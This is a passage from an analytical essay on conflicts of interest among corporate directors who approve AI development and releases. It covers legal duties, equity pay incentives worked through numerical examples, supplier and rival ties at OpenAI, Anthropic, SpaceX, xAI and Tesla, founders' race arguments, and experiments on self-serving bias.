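# Conflicts of interest when corporate boards approve transformative technologies

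## What a board approves and when a director has a conflict

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Shareholders elect most boards, and the board hires the chief executive, sets that person's pay and approves the company's largest commitments. Some boards now decide whether to build or release technologies that could change how whole societies live and work, and that could injure people who are neither shareholders nor customers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main case today. The directors who vote on these decisions often stand to gain from one outcome, through their shares, their jobs, a stake in a supplier or a reputation tied to the project. Company law has long had detailed rules for some of these interests but has very few for others.

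### Which decisions reach the board

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, and Texas law is similar. In practice, directors meet a handful of times a year and delegate nearly everything. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, write that the board of a typical startup still hires and fires senior managers, approves pay, stock options and the budget, and guides long-term choices such as a sale of the company. Venture capital funds usually insist on board seats when they invest in startups, because a seat is one way to reduce their risk.

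At an AI company, computing contracts are among the largest items on that list. Developers need enormous data centres and commit to them well before they know what the resulting models will earn. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a contract to buy computing from Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. A commitment this large would ordinarily go to both companies' boards.

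Boards also decide on investments and mergers, such as SpaceX's purchase of Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. They approve changes to corporate structure, such as the October 2025 reorganisation that placed the business of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under a nonprofit foundation. They also consider the company's general policy on what safety tests a model must pass, and sometimes the release of a particular model. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* uses the choice whether to deploy a given AI system as its example of a decision in which directors may weigh effects on the outside world.

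Managers usually handle the rest alone. They choose training data and experiments within the approved budget, set prices, ship routine updates, staff the safety teams and judge whether an odd test result needs attention. Each company sets this division of authority in its bylaws and internal delegation rules, because no statute does, and AI companies publish little about their delegation rules. The division matters because managers also prepare the papers directors use to make decisions. When a board votes on releasing a model, managers may have designed it a year earlier, using data centres the board agreed to pay for a year before that, so refusing would be very expensive.

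### What counts as a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to decide for others and an interest that could sway the decision, whether or not it does. A judge who owns shares in the defendant has a conflict even if the judge would have ruled the same way without them, and a conflicted director may well vote for the option that is best for the company. Saying that a director has a conflict therefore gives a reason for someone else to check the decision or take it over, without accusing the director of wrongdoing. Directors can also be lazy or lie without having a conflict.

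A practical reason to define the term this way is that outsiders can verify a shareholding or a seat on another board, but rarely a motive. Directors themselves may not know how much an interest has influenced them.

A director has an actual conflict when a matter now before them affects their own interests, and a potential conflict when such a matter could foreseeably come up. SpaceX, for example, warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that conflicts could arise between the company and Musk's other businesses, and noted that nothing restricted Musk from competing with SpaceX, according to an unofficial copy of a news report on the filing. This potential conflict became an actual one when SpaceX discussed a merger with Tesla, which Musk also runs, because better terms for one company's shareholders meant worse terms for the other's. Both companies handed the talks to special committees,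 which are groups of directors without a personal stake who can negotiate or reject a deal. The committees could not agree on valuation and other key terms, and the talks ended in December 2026, as Betz (2026) reports in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement*.

Financial interests are the easiest to find. They include shares, options, a salary, a loan, or part-ownership of a customer or supplier. Delaware courts ask whether a benefit is large enough to put the particular director's impartiality in doubt, so a sum that would compromise a retired professor may not compromise a billionaire. Timing can matter too. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, found that Musk held Tesla share awards that would pay out fast if Tesla and SpaceX combined, so a decision to merge would also affect his pay.

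Many ties involve no payment. A director may be an old friend of the chief executive, or an employee whose career the chief executive controls. A director may also sit on two boards and owe a duty to each. Lambert notes that the chair of Tesla's pay committee is also a SpaceX director. In a negotiation between the two companies, that person would have owed both sides a good bargain. Reputation can matter too, because a director who championed a product in public will find it awkward to vote to withdraw it.

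Belief is the hardest tie to classify. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and within a week agreed to take him back. Fan and Nguyen quote a commentator who saw two tribes in the dispute, one committed to the company's founding promise to serve humanity and the other to the usual Silicon Valley practice of releasing products as fast as possible. Members of either tribe could vote against their own financial interest and still be far from neutral. Courts do not generally treat a conviction as a disqualifying interest, and it is hard to see how they could, since a director with no view of the company's purpose would be of little use. But a conviction can determine a director's vote as much as a shareholding can, and directors do not have to declare it.

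### The duties of care and loyalty

American directors owe their company two main duties, care and loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. In the standard illustration, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent for agreeing to sell it after a meeting of about two hours, with no written valuation in front of them. Delaware's legislature responded the next year by allowing companies to adopt a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness. Such clauses are now close to universal among large companies, but they do not cover breaches of the duty of loyalty.

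The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests before their own. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a candy company bought control of the struggling Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with the candy company's money, premises and staff. The Delaware Supreme Court made him hand over the Pepsi shares. Delaware courts also treat the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. It requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system that reports the company's central risks, and to pay attention to it.

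When shareholders challenge a board decision in court, the judge starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that an informed, unconflicted decision made in good faith should stand. The judge does not assess whether the decision was wise. Shareholders must first put forward facts suggesting that the directors were conflicted, uninformed or acting in bad faith, or the case normally ends. If they do, the court may apply a much stricter test called entire fairness, which requires the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Defenders of the rule usually argue that judges know less about business than directors do, that hindsight makes failed gambles look reckless, and that shareholders want directors to take risks because they can spread their money over many companies.

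Texas went further in 2025. It wrote the presumption into statute for listed companies and others that opt in, and required shareholders who overcome it to also prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Tesla and SpaceX are Texas corporations.

British law starts from a stricter position. Under the Companies Act 2006, a director must avoid any situation in which a personal interest conflicts, or could conflict, with the company's. The duty applies even if the company could not have used an opportunity the director took. Other directors with no interest in the matter can authorise the situation in advance, but the conflicted director's vote does not count. In a public company, they can do this only if its constitution allows it. A director's deals with the company fall under separate rules based on disclosure.

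Directors owe these duties to the company and, through it, to its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives its public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

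The balancing obligation is real but weak. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and under Delaware's statute they need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone injured by an AI system cannot sue on this ground. Anthropic concedes that the form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them directly accountable for doing so, and gives this as a reason it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of its board. Under the same statute, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict in a balancing decision unless it would create one at an ordinary company. A director of a public benefit corporation can therefore own a large amount of its stock and still be legally disinterested when voting on how much risk the public should bear for the sake of that stock's value.

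### One director's gain and the whole board's gain

That provision touches on a distinction that recurs throughout this subject. In some cases, a director gains at the company's expense. In others, all or nearly all the directors share an interest because they gain along with the company, while people outside it carry the risk.

In a hypothetical individual conflict, a director owns 5 percent of company A and 40 percent of company B, and A buys B for $1 billion more than B is worth. The director loses $50 million as a shareholder of A but gains $400 million as a shareholder of B, for a net gain of $350 million. A's other shareholders lose $950 million. They can be identified, their loss can be measured against the legal concept of a fair price, and they can sue.

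Suppose that an AI company worth $500 billion must decide whether to release a model. The release has a 99 percent chance of adding $20 billion to the company's value and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs outsiders $5 trillion, in which case claims for damages wipe out the company's entire value. The shareholders' expected gain is 0.99 × $20 billion − 0.01 × $500 billion, or $14.8 billion. Outsiders, even if they collect everything the company owns, face an expected loss of 0.01 × $4,500 billion, or $45 billion, before counting any benefit they get from the model. The gap exists because limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. Every director who holds shares has an expected gain from voting yes, without taking any money from the company. If the directors read the test results and took advice first, the business judgment rule would normally protect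 their vote.

Company law developed around the first case. Its idea of loyalty comes from the law of trusts, where one person manages another's property and the obvious danger is theft or something close to it. Its remedies are designed for cases where the victim is inside the company, which can recover the money. Its procedures depend on somebody being free of the interest, so that the conflicted director can step aside and the other directors or the shareholders can decide. When everyone shares the interest, no disinterested person is left to decide. Shareholders also have no reason to see a shared interest in the company's success as a defect, and companies pay directors in stock to create that interest.

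Lawmakers left the protection of outsiders to other fields, chiefly regulation and personal injury law. This works tolerably when a company can pay for the harm it causes, or when a regulator understands the product before it reaches the public. We can't safely assume either condition for a new technology that could do damage on a very large scale, so the protection of outsiders then depends more on what directors are willing to refuse.

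A single transaction can raise both problems. When SpaceX bought xAI, Musk was on both sides of the deal, which gave him an individual conflict over the price. The combined company's directors and shareholders may then all lean the same way on how cautiously to develop AI.

### The five companies

OpenAI runs its business through OpenAI Group, a Delaware public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent, but only the Foundation appoints the board. These percentages date from the October 2025 restructuring and may have changed since. The Foundation's holdings, including rights to further shares, were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

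Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Under the structure described in Anthropic's filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

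Tesla is a listed Texas corporation with one vote per share. Musk is its chief executive and largest shareholder but has no majority, so the board depends on the votes of other investors. In December 2026 they re-elected its chair, Robyn Denholm, for a term through 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, develops the Grok models. It acquired the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in turn on 2 February 2026, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out, so final authority over xAI now lies with SpaceX's board.

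SpaceX is a Texas corporation that went public in June 2026, with Musk as chief executive and chairman. His Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. Only a vote of that class can remove him from any of his posts, so he would have to vote against himself to be removed (Fortune, 2026).

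## How equity, pay and business ties favour going ahead

Since the 1970s economists have recommended paying managers and directors partly in shares, so that managers don't coast, expand the company for their own benefit or avoid any risk that might lose them their jobs. This is reasonable in most companies, but it becomes a problem when a decision could do more damage than the company can pay for. How serious the problem is depends on the form of the pay.

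### A worked example

Suppose a company worth $100 billion must decide whether to release a new AI model. The release has a 90% chance of adding $50 billion to the company's value and a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth, so its victims bear the other $900 billion.

One director owns 0.1 percent of the shares. A second holds options, which give the right to buy 0.1 percent of the shares later at today's price. The second director profits if the price rises and loses nothing if it collapses. A third director gets a fixed annual fee.

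| | Release goes well (90%) | Disaster (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | +$50bn | −$1tn | −$55bn |
| People outside the company | 0 | −$900bn | −$90bn |
| The company | +$50bn | −$100bn | +$35bn |
| Director with 0.1% of the shares | +$50m | −$100m | +$35m |
| Director with options over 0.1% | +$50m | 0 | +$45m |
| Director on a fixed fee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figure for society, 0.9 × $50 billion − 0.1 × $1 trillion, leaves out what users gain from the model beyond what they pay for it. If that gain exceeded about $61 billion in the good case, the release would be worthwhile for society too.

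If every director holds shares or options and announces the amount at the start of the meeting, the directors learn that their colleagues expect to gain $35 million or $45 million from a yes vote. They all still stand to gain from approval, so there is no disinterested director who could take over the decision. Disclosure can still help someone outside the board who has the power to act on it.

Full liability would give the company an expected loss from the release. If the law made it insure against the whole $1 trillion of harm, a fair premium would be $100 billion, paid whatever happened. The company's expected gain of $45 billion would become an expected loss of $55 billion, the same as society's. The director with shares would expect to lose $55 million, and the other director's options would be worthless whether or not the harm occurred. No insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim, but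 the company would expect to lose money on the release once it had to bear more than $450 billion of the harm. Fining directors personally is less promising, because companies usually insure their directors and promise to reimburse them. To deter them, the fine would also have to exceed $350 million for the director with shares and $450 million for the one with options.

Deferred pay is a weaker safeguard against biased votes than it looks. Making directors keep their shares for ten years stops them selling before a disaster comes to light, but a director who holds 0.1 percent of the shares for the full period still has an expected gain of $35 million from voting yes. Deferred pay creates an expected loss from a yes vote only if it does not grow with the share price and the director forfeits it after a disaster. A director whose only reward was $5 million on those terms would have an expected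 loss of $500,000 from voting yes. If the same director also kept 0.1 percent of the shares, the deferred sum would have to exceed $350 million to outweigh the expected gain on those shares.

A fixed fee does not depend on how a director votes, so the director can use their own judgement. But it also allows inattention, the problem companies adopted equity pay to fix. And a director who wants to keep receiving the fee has a reason not to annoy whoever controls reappointment.

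### The SpaceX awards

SpaceX's prospectus sets out the terms of two very large share awards that its board made to Elon Musk in early 2026. One of them, granted on 13 January, consists of 1 billion restricted shares, which he will not own outright until he meets certain conditions. The shares vest in 15 equal portions, one for each $500 billion in market value the company reaches, up to $7.5 trillion. No portion vests until SpaceX has also established a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants. Fortune (2026) put the potential value at $600 billion or more, on top of roughly 5 billion shares that Musk already held, worth about $700 billion at the expected listing value of $1.75 trillion.

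The second award has more to do with AI. In November 2025 xAI promised Musk a block of shares at each of 12 valuation milestones, provided only that he stayed in his job. By the time SpaceX bought xAI and took over this promise, Musk had met the first milestone and earned about 25 million shares. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the award and those shares, and gave him 302,072,285 restricted shares instead. These vest in 12 portions at market values from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion, provided that SpaceX has completed data centres off Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. A terawatt is already a rate, so "a year" is unclear, but if the figure means electrical power, it is almost thirty times what the world now generates on average.

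Musk therefore gets paid for raising the company's market value and for finishing two engineering projects. Neither award has a condition about injuries, safety tests on xAI's models, regulators' findings or any other harm to people outside the company. SpaceX planned to adopt a policy for recovering executives' pay that meets the stock exchange's rules, but those rules apply when a company has to correct its accounts, not when its product is dangerous. Harm to outsiders would reduce the awards only by lowering the share price.

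Both projects are so far off that the awards may have little effect on any decision SpaceX makes next year. The shares Musk already owns matter more. At a market value of $1.75 trillion, a 1 percent rise was worth about $7 billion to him, whether or not SpaceX ever builds a colony. The awards do, however, immediately let him vote all of the restricted shares before he has earned them.

SpaceX's outside directors received no cash or equity for their board service in 2025, but they still had a stake in the company. Several run investment firms, and the board considered their own and their firms' SpaceX holdings when it judged whether they were independent.

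### Founders' stakes at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 May 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, disclosed a stake in the company worth nearly $30 billion while testifying in the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business. Newsday (2026) reports that Brockman had put in no money of his own and that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which makes his stake about 3.5 percent. In the worked example, the holder of a stake that size would expect to gain $1.2 billion from the release.

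Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he had not given most of his stake to OpenAI's nonprofit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), the lawyer also confronted him with a line from his 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The line shows that Brockman thought about money, but most people do, and Musk, whose lawyer chose it, runs a competitor. The size of the stake is better evidence because it creates a conflict whatever Brockman's motives are. Brockman lost his seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023 and returned days later as an executive without one, but executives decide much of what directors see. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has said that he holds no OpenAI shares, though he has invested in companies that do business with it.

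Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculates from Anthropic's filing that each of its seven founders owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4 percent of the company. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors. At the listing price of $83 a share, each founder was worth around $20 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026). All seven have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the pledges at $112 billion and notes that the sum changes with the share price. Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

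A founder who keeps the pledge gives up a great deal but still has a conflict of interest. In the worked example, a founder with 1.4 percent would expect to gain $490 million from the release and would keep $98 million after giving away four-fifths. The donated part also contributes to the conflict, since someone who believes their gifts will save lives has a reason to want the gifts to be bigger. At the listing price, the fifth that each founder would keep comes to $4 billion, which is more than the $3.7 billion estimate of each founder's entire net worth that Fortune (2026) cited in January 2026.

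The staff have similar interests. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion shares' worth of other equity awards. Together these were worth more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees, and an outside estimate suggests that up to 2,800 of them hold more than $10 million each. Some of these people test the models and write the reports that directors rely on. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board are an exception, because the company requires them to have no financial stake.

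### Does option pay make companies take more risk?

There is a fair amount of research on how pay affects risk-taking, nearly all of it about chief executives. Simply comparing companies that pay in options with those that don't would mislead, because companies with risky businesses may prefer to pay in options.

Many boards fix a chief executive's option grants for several years at a time, so the grants tend to jump when a new cycle begins, on a schedule the board chose long before. In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend (2017) used these jumps as something close to an experiment. They found that a 10 percent increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 percent. Most of the increase came from extra borrowing, which is a very different kind of risk from releasing a dangerous product.

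Rachel Hayes, Michael Lemmon and Mingming Qiu (2012) got a different answer in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*. American companies cut back sharply on options after a 2005 accounting rule made them count the cost against profits. If options cause risk-taking, these companies should have become more cautious, but the study found little evidence of this in their investment or borrowing.

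Two other studies come closer to the problem of harm. *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, by Todd Gormley, David Matsa and Todd Milbourn (2013), looked at companies after scientists identified a chemical their workers handled as a likely cause of cancer, which exposed the companies to future lawsuits. Managers whose pay depended less on options responded more cautiously by borrowing less, cutting research and building up cash. These steps protect the company's finances, not its workers. *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015), found more product safety problems at companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving executives. This evidence is a correlation, so a third factor could explain both the pay and the safety problems.

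Stock options probably make executives more willing to take risks, but the effect is modest and inconsistent. No study covers a decision that could cost outsiders many times what the company is worth.

Defenders of equity pay have a good reply to the worked example, which is that equity also exposes directors to losses. The director with shares loses $100 million in the disaster, twice what the release can bring in, and a founder whose whole fortune is in one company has more reason to fear its collapse than a diversified investor. The reply fails for options struck at today's price, whose holder would favour release at any probability of disaster short of certainty. For shares, its strength depends on the probability of disaster, p. The director with shares votes no once 100p exceeds 50(1 − p), which happens when p is above one-third. Society should refuse once 1,000p exceeds 50(1 − p),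 which happens when p is above about 4.8 percent. Between those two figures, a director who owns shares has a financial reason to approve a release that society should not want.

The 2008 financial crisis tested whether the prospect of heavy personal losses restrains executives. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz, 2011) studied nearly a hundred large American banks and found that their chief executives did not sell off their shares before the crash, and that they lost very large sums. The banks whose chief executives had interests most closely aligned with shareholders' did no better than others, and by some measures did worse. Apparently the executives didn't see the disaster coming, in which case the prospect of ruin could not have restrained them. Some executives had already taken money out. *The Wages of Failure* (Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen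 and Holger Spamann, 2010) calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns collected about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion.

The reply does get stronger as AI companies grow. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so on paper it could cover the whole loss in the example. In practice, a company's market value would fall well before the claims were settled, and courts might not hold a developer responsible for everything other people did with its model.

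### Investors who are also suppliers

Other companies also have an interest in these decisions, because the largest investors in AI developers often sell them chips and computing power. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, so it bears roughly 27 cents of every dollar that OpenAI wastes. It also earns a profit margin on every dollar that OpenAI spends with it. If that margin is above 27 percent, Microsoft makes a net gain even when OpenAI buys computing power it does not need. An investor that is also a supplier therefore has one more reason than an ordinary shareholder to favour a larger and faster programme.

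The soundest figures on how much money flows this way come from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026. The Deep Dive (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion for cloud computing, research support and related services, about half of its total costs of $34 billion. The financial newsletter capefearadvisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, breaks the payments down into $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for serving customers and $527 million for sales and marketing. The Financial Times verified the leaked accounts, according to a summary posted alongside Woo's *OpenAI Burned $3.7 Billion in First Three Months of 2026*.

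Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information on OpenAI's confidential stock market filing, puts spending with all related parties at 45 percent for the first quarter of 2026. It also reports that OpenAI's income from related parties that quarter was $758 million, 12 times the figure a year earlier, and that OpenAI paid for $488 million of computing with its own shares. The article is second-hand and openly hostile to Altman, so the audited figure for 2025 is safer to use, though the two are broadly consistent.

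An outsider can't tell from these totals whether OpenAI paid a fair price. It had to buy computing from somebody, and few companies can supply that much. Microsoft is also no longer the only investor with something to sell to OpenAI. Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI in March 2026.

Anthropic has similar ties to Amazon and Google. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent at the listing, for a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion. Microsoft, Nvidia and several other chip companies bought shares at the same time. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing.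 Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Anthropic's models and keep a fee. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. All three also compete with Anthropic, which warns investors that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can vote on a release. The contracts probably matter more. Spread evenly, the two spending commitments come to about $2.3 billion a month. If Anthropic's board held back a model for three months, the company would still owe almost $7 billion, although it could use some of the capacity to run its existing models. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's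 $42bn chip notes*, so a delay that reduced revenue could put funding at risk. Directors who own no shares would still have to take these costs seriously, because they fall on the company.

Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts worth about $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX discloses payments of $885 million in 2025 and $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. Gracias has an individual conflict over the price of those leases, and he stands to gain if xAI needs more equipment. The board did not list him as an independent director, but it expected to put him on the committee that sets executives' pay.

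### Directors with a stake in a rival

Some business ties can favour delay. A director who has invested in a competitor may prefer the company to move slowly, or may learn things in the boardroom that would help the competitor.

*AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, December 2023) described three prominent cases. Reid Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and had co-founded Inflection AI, whose assistant, Pi, competed with Microsoft's Copilot. Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, Facebook's parent company, while his venture capital firm held stakes in OpenAI, Mistral AI and Character AI. John Doerr sat on the board of Google's parent, Alphabet, and chaired Kleiner Perkins, an investor in a cloud platform that competed with Google's, although he had stepped back from new investments years earlier.

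The governance specialists Meyer interviewed disagreed about what to do. Nell Minow and Charles Elson thought such directors should give up one of their roles. Minow doubted that leaving the room for certain votes would be enough, because AI affects every part of these companies' operations and strategy. David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer, replied that companies often invite people onto boards for their deep knowledge of the industry, and that the region has prospered by letting knowledge move between companies. Both sides have a point, but Minow's has become harder to answer as these boards have discussed AI more.

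Inflection soon stopped being much of a rival. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and reportedly agreed to pay the company about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Hoffman remained a Microsoft director and had a stake in Inflection, so his conflict of interest was now over a transaction rather than competition. Andreessen's firm invested in xAI, another of Meta's competitors, in 2024. Shareholders re-elected both Andreessen and Doerr in 2025.

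Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust statute, is a narrow rule that bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Its text covers corporations above certain size thresholds, whether listed or not, although Meyer reports that it covers only listed companies. Owning shares in a competitor does not violate it. Securities rules also help little, since companies must disclose significant transactions with a director's other businesses but not that those businesses compete.

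A newer overlap arose when SpaceX bought xAI and so began competing with Google's Gemini models. Donald Harrison, a senior Google executive, had been on SpaceX's board since 2015, when it was a rocket company in which Google had just invested. Whether the Clayton Act applies would depend on Harrison's formal position at Google and on how much the two companies' sales overlap, and the Act allows a one-year grace period when a change in the business creates the problem. SpaceX nevertheless classed him as independent before its listing. Its board noted that he worked for a company that did business with SpaceX and that the payments were below the stock exchange's limit, a test that does not cover competition.

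## How a founder's conviction shapes what a board asks

A director who owns no shares, collects a fixed fee and does no business with the company can still be a poor judge of its main project. They may have joined the board because they admired the founder, and they may have learned nearly everything they know about the project from the founder.

### From enthusiasm to an unexamined conflict

The founder's influence starts with the agenda. A founder who is certain that a product will do good rarely asks the board whether to build it. The directors are asked to choose between two data centres, or between launching in March and in May, and anyone who would rather not launch has to raise a subject that nobody else planned to discuss. Managers at ordinary companies also narrow the board's choices. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), by Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, examines the minutes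 of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. Managers gave directors only one option on 99 percent of the issues, and the directors disagreed with the chief executive about 3 percent of the time. Much of that agreement may be healthy, since sensible managers don't bring proposals that the board is bound to reject. But directors who are given only one option get little practice at comparing a plan with its alternatives.

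Managers also write the board papers and can slant them without lying. An engineer who believes in a product might report that testing found no critical failures, while a sceptic with the same results might report 11 failures and add that nobody yet knows how serious three of them are.

Most founders have a say in who joins the board, and they tend to invite people who like the project or whose names will impress investors. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen found that chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs over poor results when more of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office. Famous directors have further reasons to defer to the founder, because they often know little about the technology and they have already lent the project their reputation.

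If a director objects anyway, the founder can reply that a less careful competitor will build the same thing. A vote against the project then looks like a vote for the competitor, and the cautious director seems irresponsible. By this point the founder's wish to go ahead no longer looks like a personal interest, even to the founder. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" in explaining why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

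### The belief that someone worse will build it

Founders of three leading AI companies have made some version of the argument that AI is coming anyway, so they should help build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, has argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but since that was unrealistic, he would try to build a good version. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, and each new one added a competitor to the race its founders worried about.

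The argument depends on several claims, one of which is that the technology will arrive whatever the company does. This is often plausible over ten years, and more plausible for AI than for most technologies, because so many well-funded companies and governments want it. But it is not true of everything that people know how to attempt. After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many people expected a cloned baby to follow, and there is still no credible report of one. Boards also usually vote on one release or a delay of a few months, rather than on whether a technology should ever exist, so the useful question is what a rival would do in those months.

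The rival must also be more dangerous. Founders are badly placed to judge this because they know their own intentions but see only their competitors' conduct. A board can ask for a comparison based on incidents, third-party safety tests, and what each company has done when caution cost it money.

Suppose the founder is right about both points. A rival has a 90 percent chance of releasing a comparable model, and that release would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster, so the risk is 9 percent if the company stays out. The company is twice as careful, so its own release carries a 5 percent risk. If the rival is just as likely to release its model as before, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 13.6 percent. Even though the company is more careful, going ahead makes the public safer only if it cuts the risk from the rival to below about 4.2 percent,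 perhaps by taking the rival's customers, spreading better safety methods or persuading a government to set rules.

The calculation also depends on the founder's opinion of the company. A founder who thinks the company's own release carries a 1 percent risk, when the true figure is 5 percent, will conclude that cutting the rival's risk from 9 percent to about 8 percent is enough to justify releasing.

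A release can also make competitors move faster. Fan and Nguyen write that the launch of ChatGPT set off a race among AI startups backed by venture capital and big technology companies. That race might have started soon anyway, but a board that counts a rival's progress as a reason to hurry should also count the company's effect on that progress. Finally, a lead protects the public only if the company is willing to give up some of it by delaying, and by the time it is ahead, the company may owe billions of dollars for computing.

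People can believe this argument sincerely even though it recommends exactly what they already wanted to do. One test is what happens when a premise fails. Many physicists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Some had other reasons to continue, including the war with Japan, but fear of a German bomb was no longer a reason. Before it votes, a board can ask the founder what news about competitors would change the recommendation, because if no news would, competitors are not the reason for going ahead.

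### Experiments on honest bias

Researchers can't easily measure bias in a boardroom, because nobody knows the right decision. In a laboratory, they can give everyone the same documents, assign sides at random and compare the results.

In 1993, a group that included Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran an experiment based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver after a collision. Eighty undergraduates and 80 law students read the same case file and played either the motorcyclist or the driver. They then guessed what a judge had awarded and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Students playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver, and put a fair settlement $17,709 higher, according to *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and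 Milyavsky, 2019). Both gaps were large relative to the actual award of $30,560. The further apart two opposing students' figures were, the less likely the pair was to settle.

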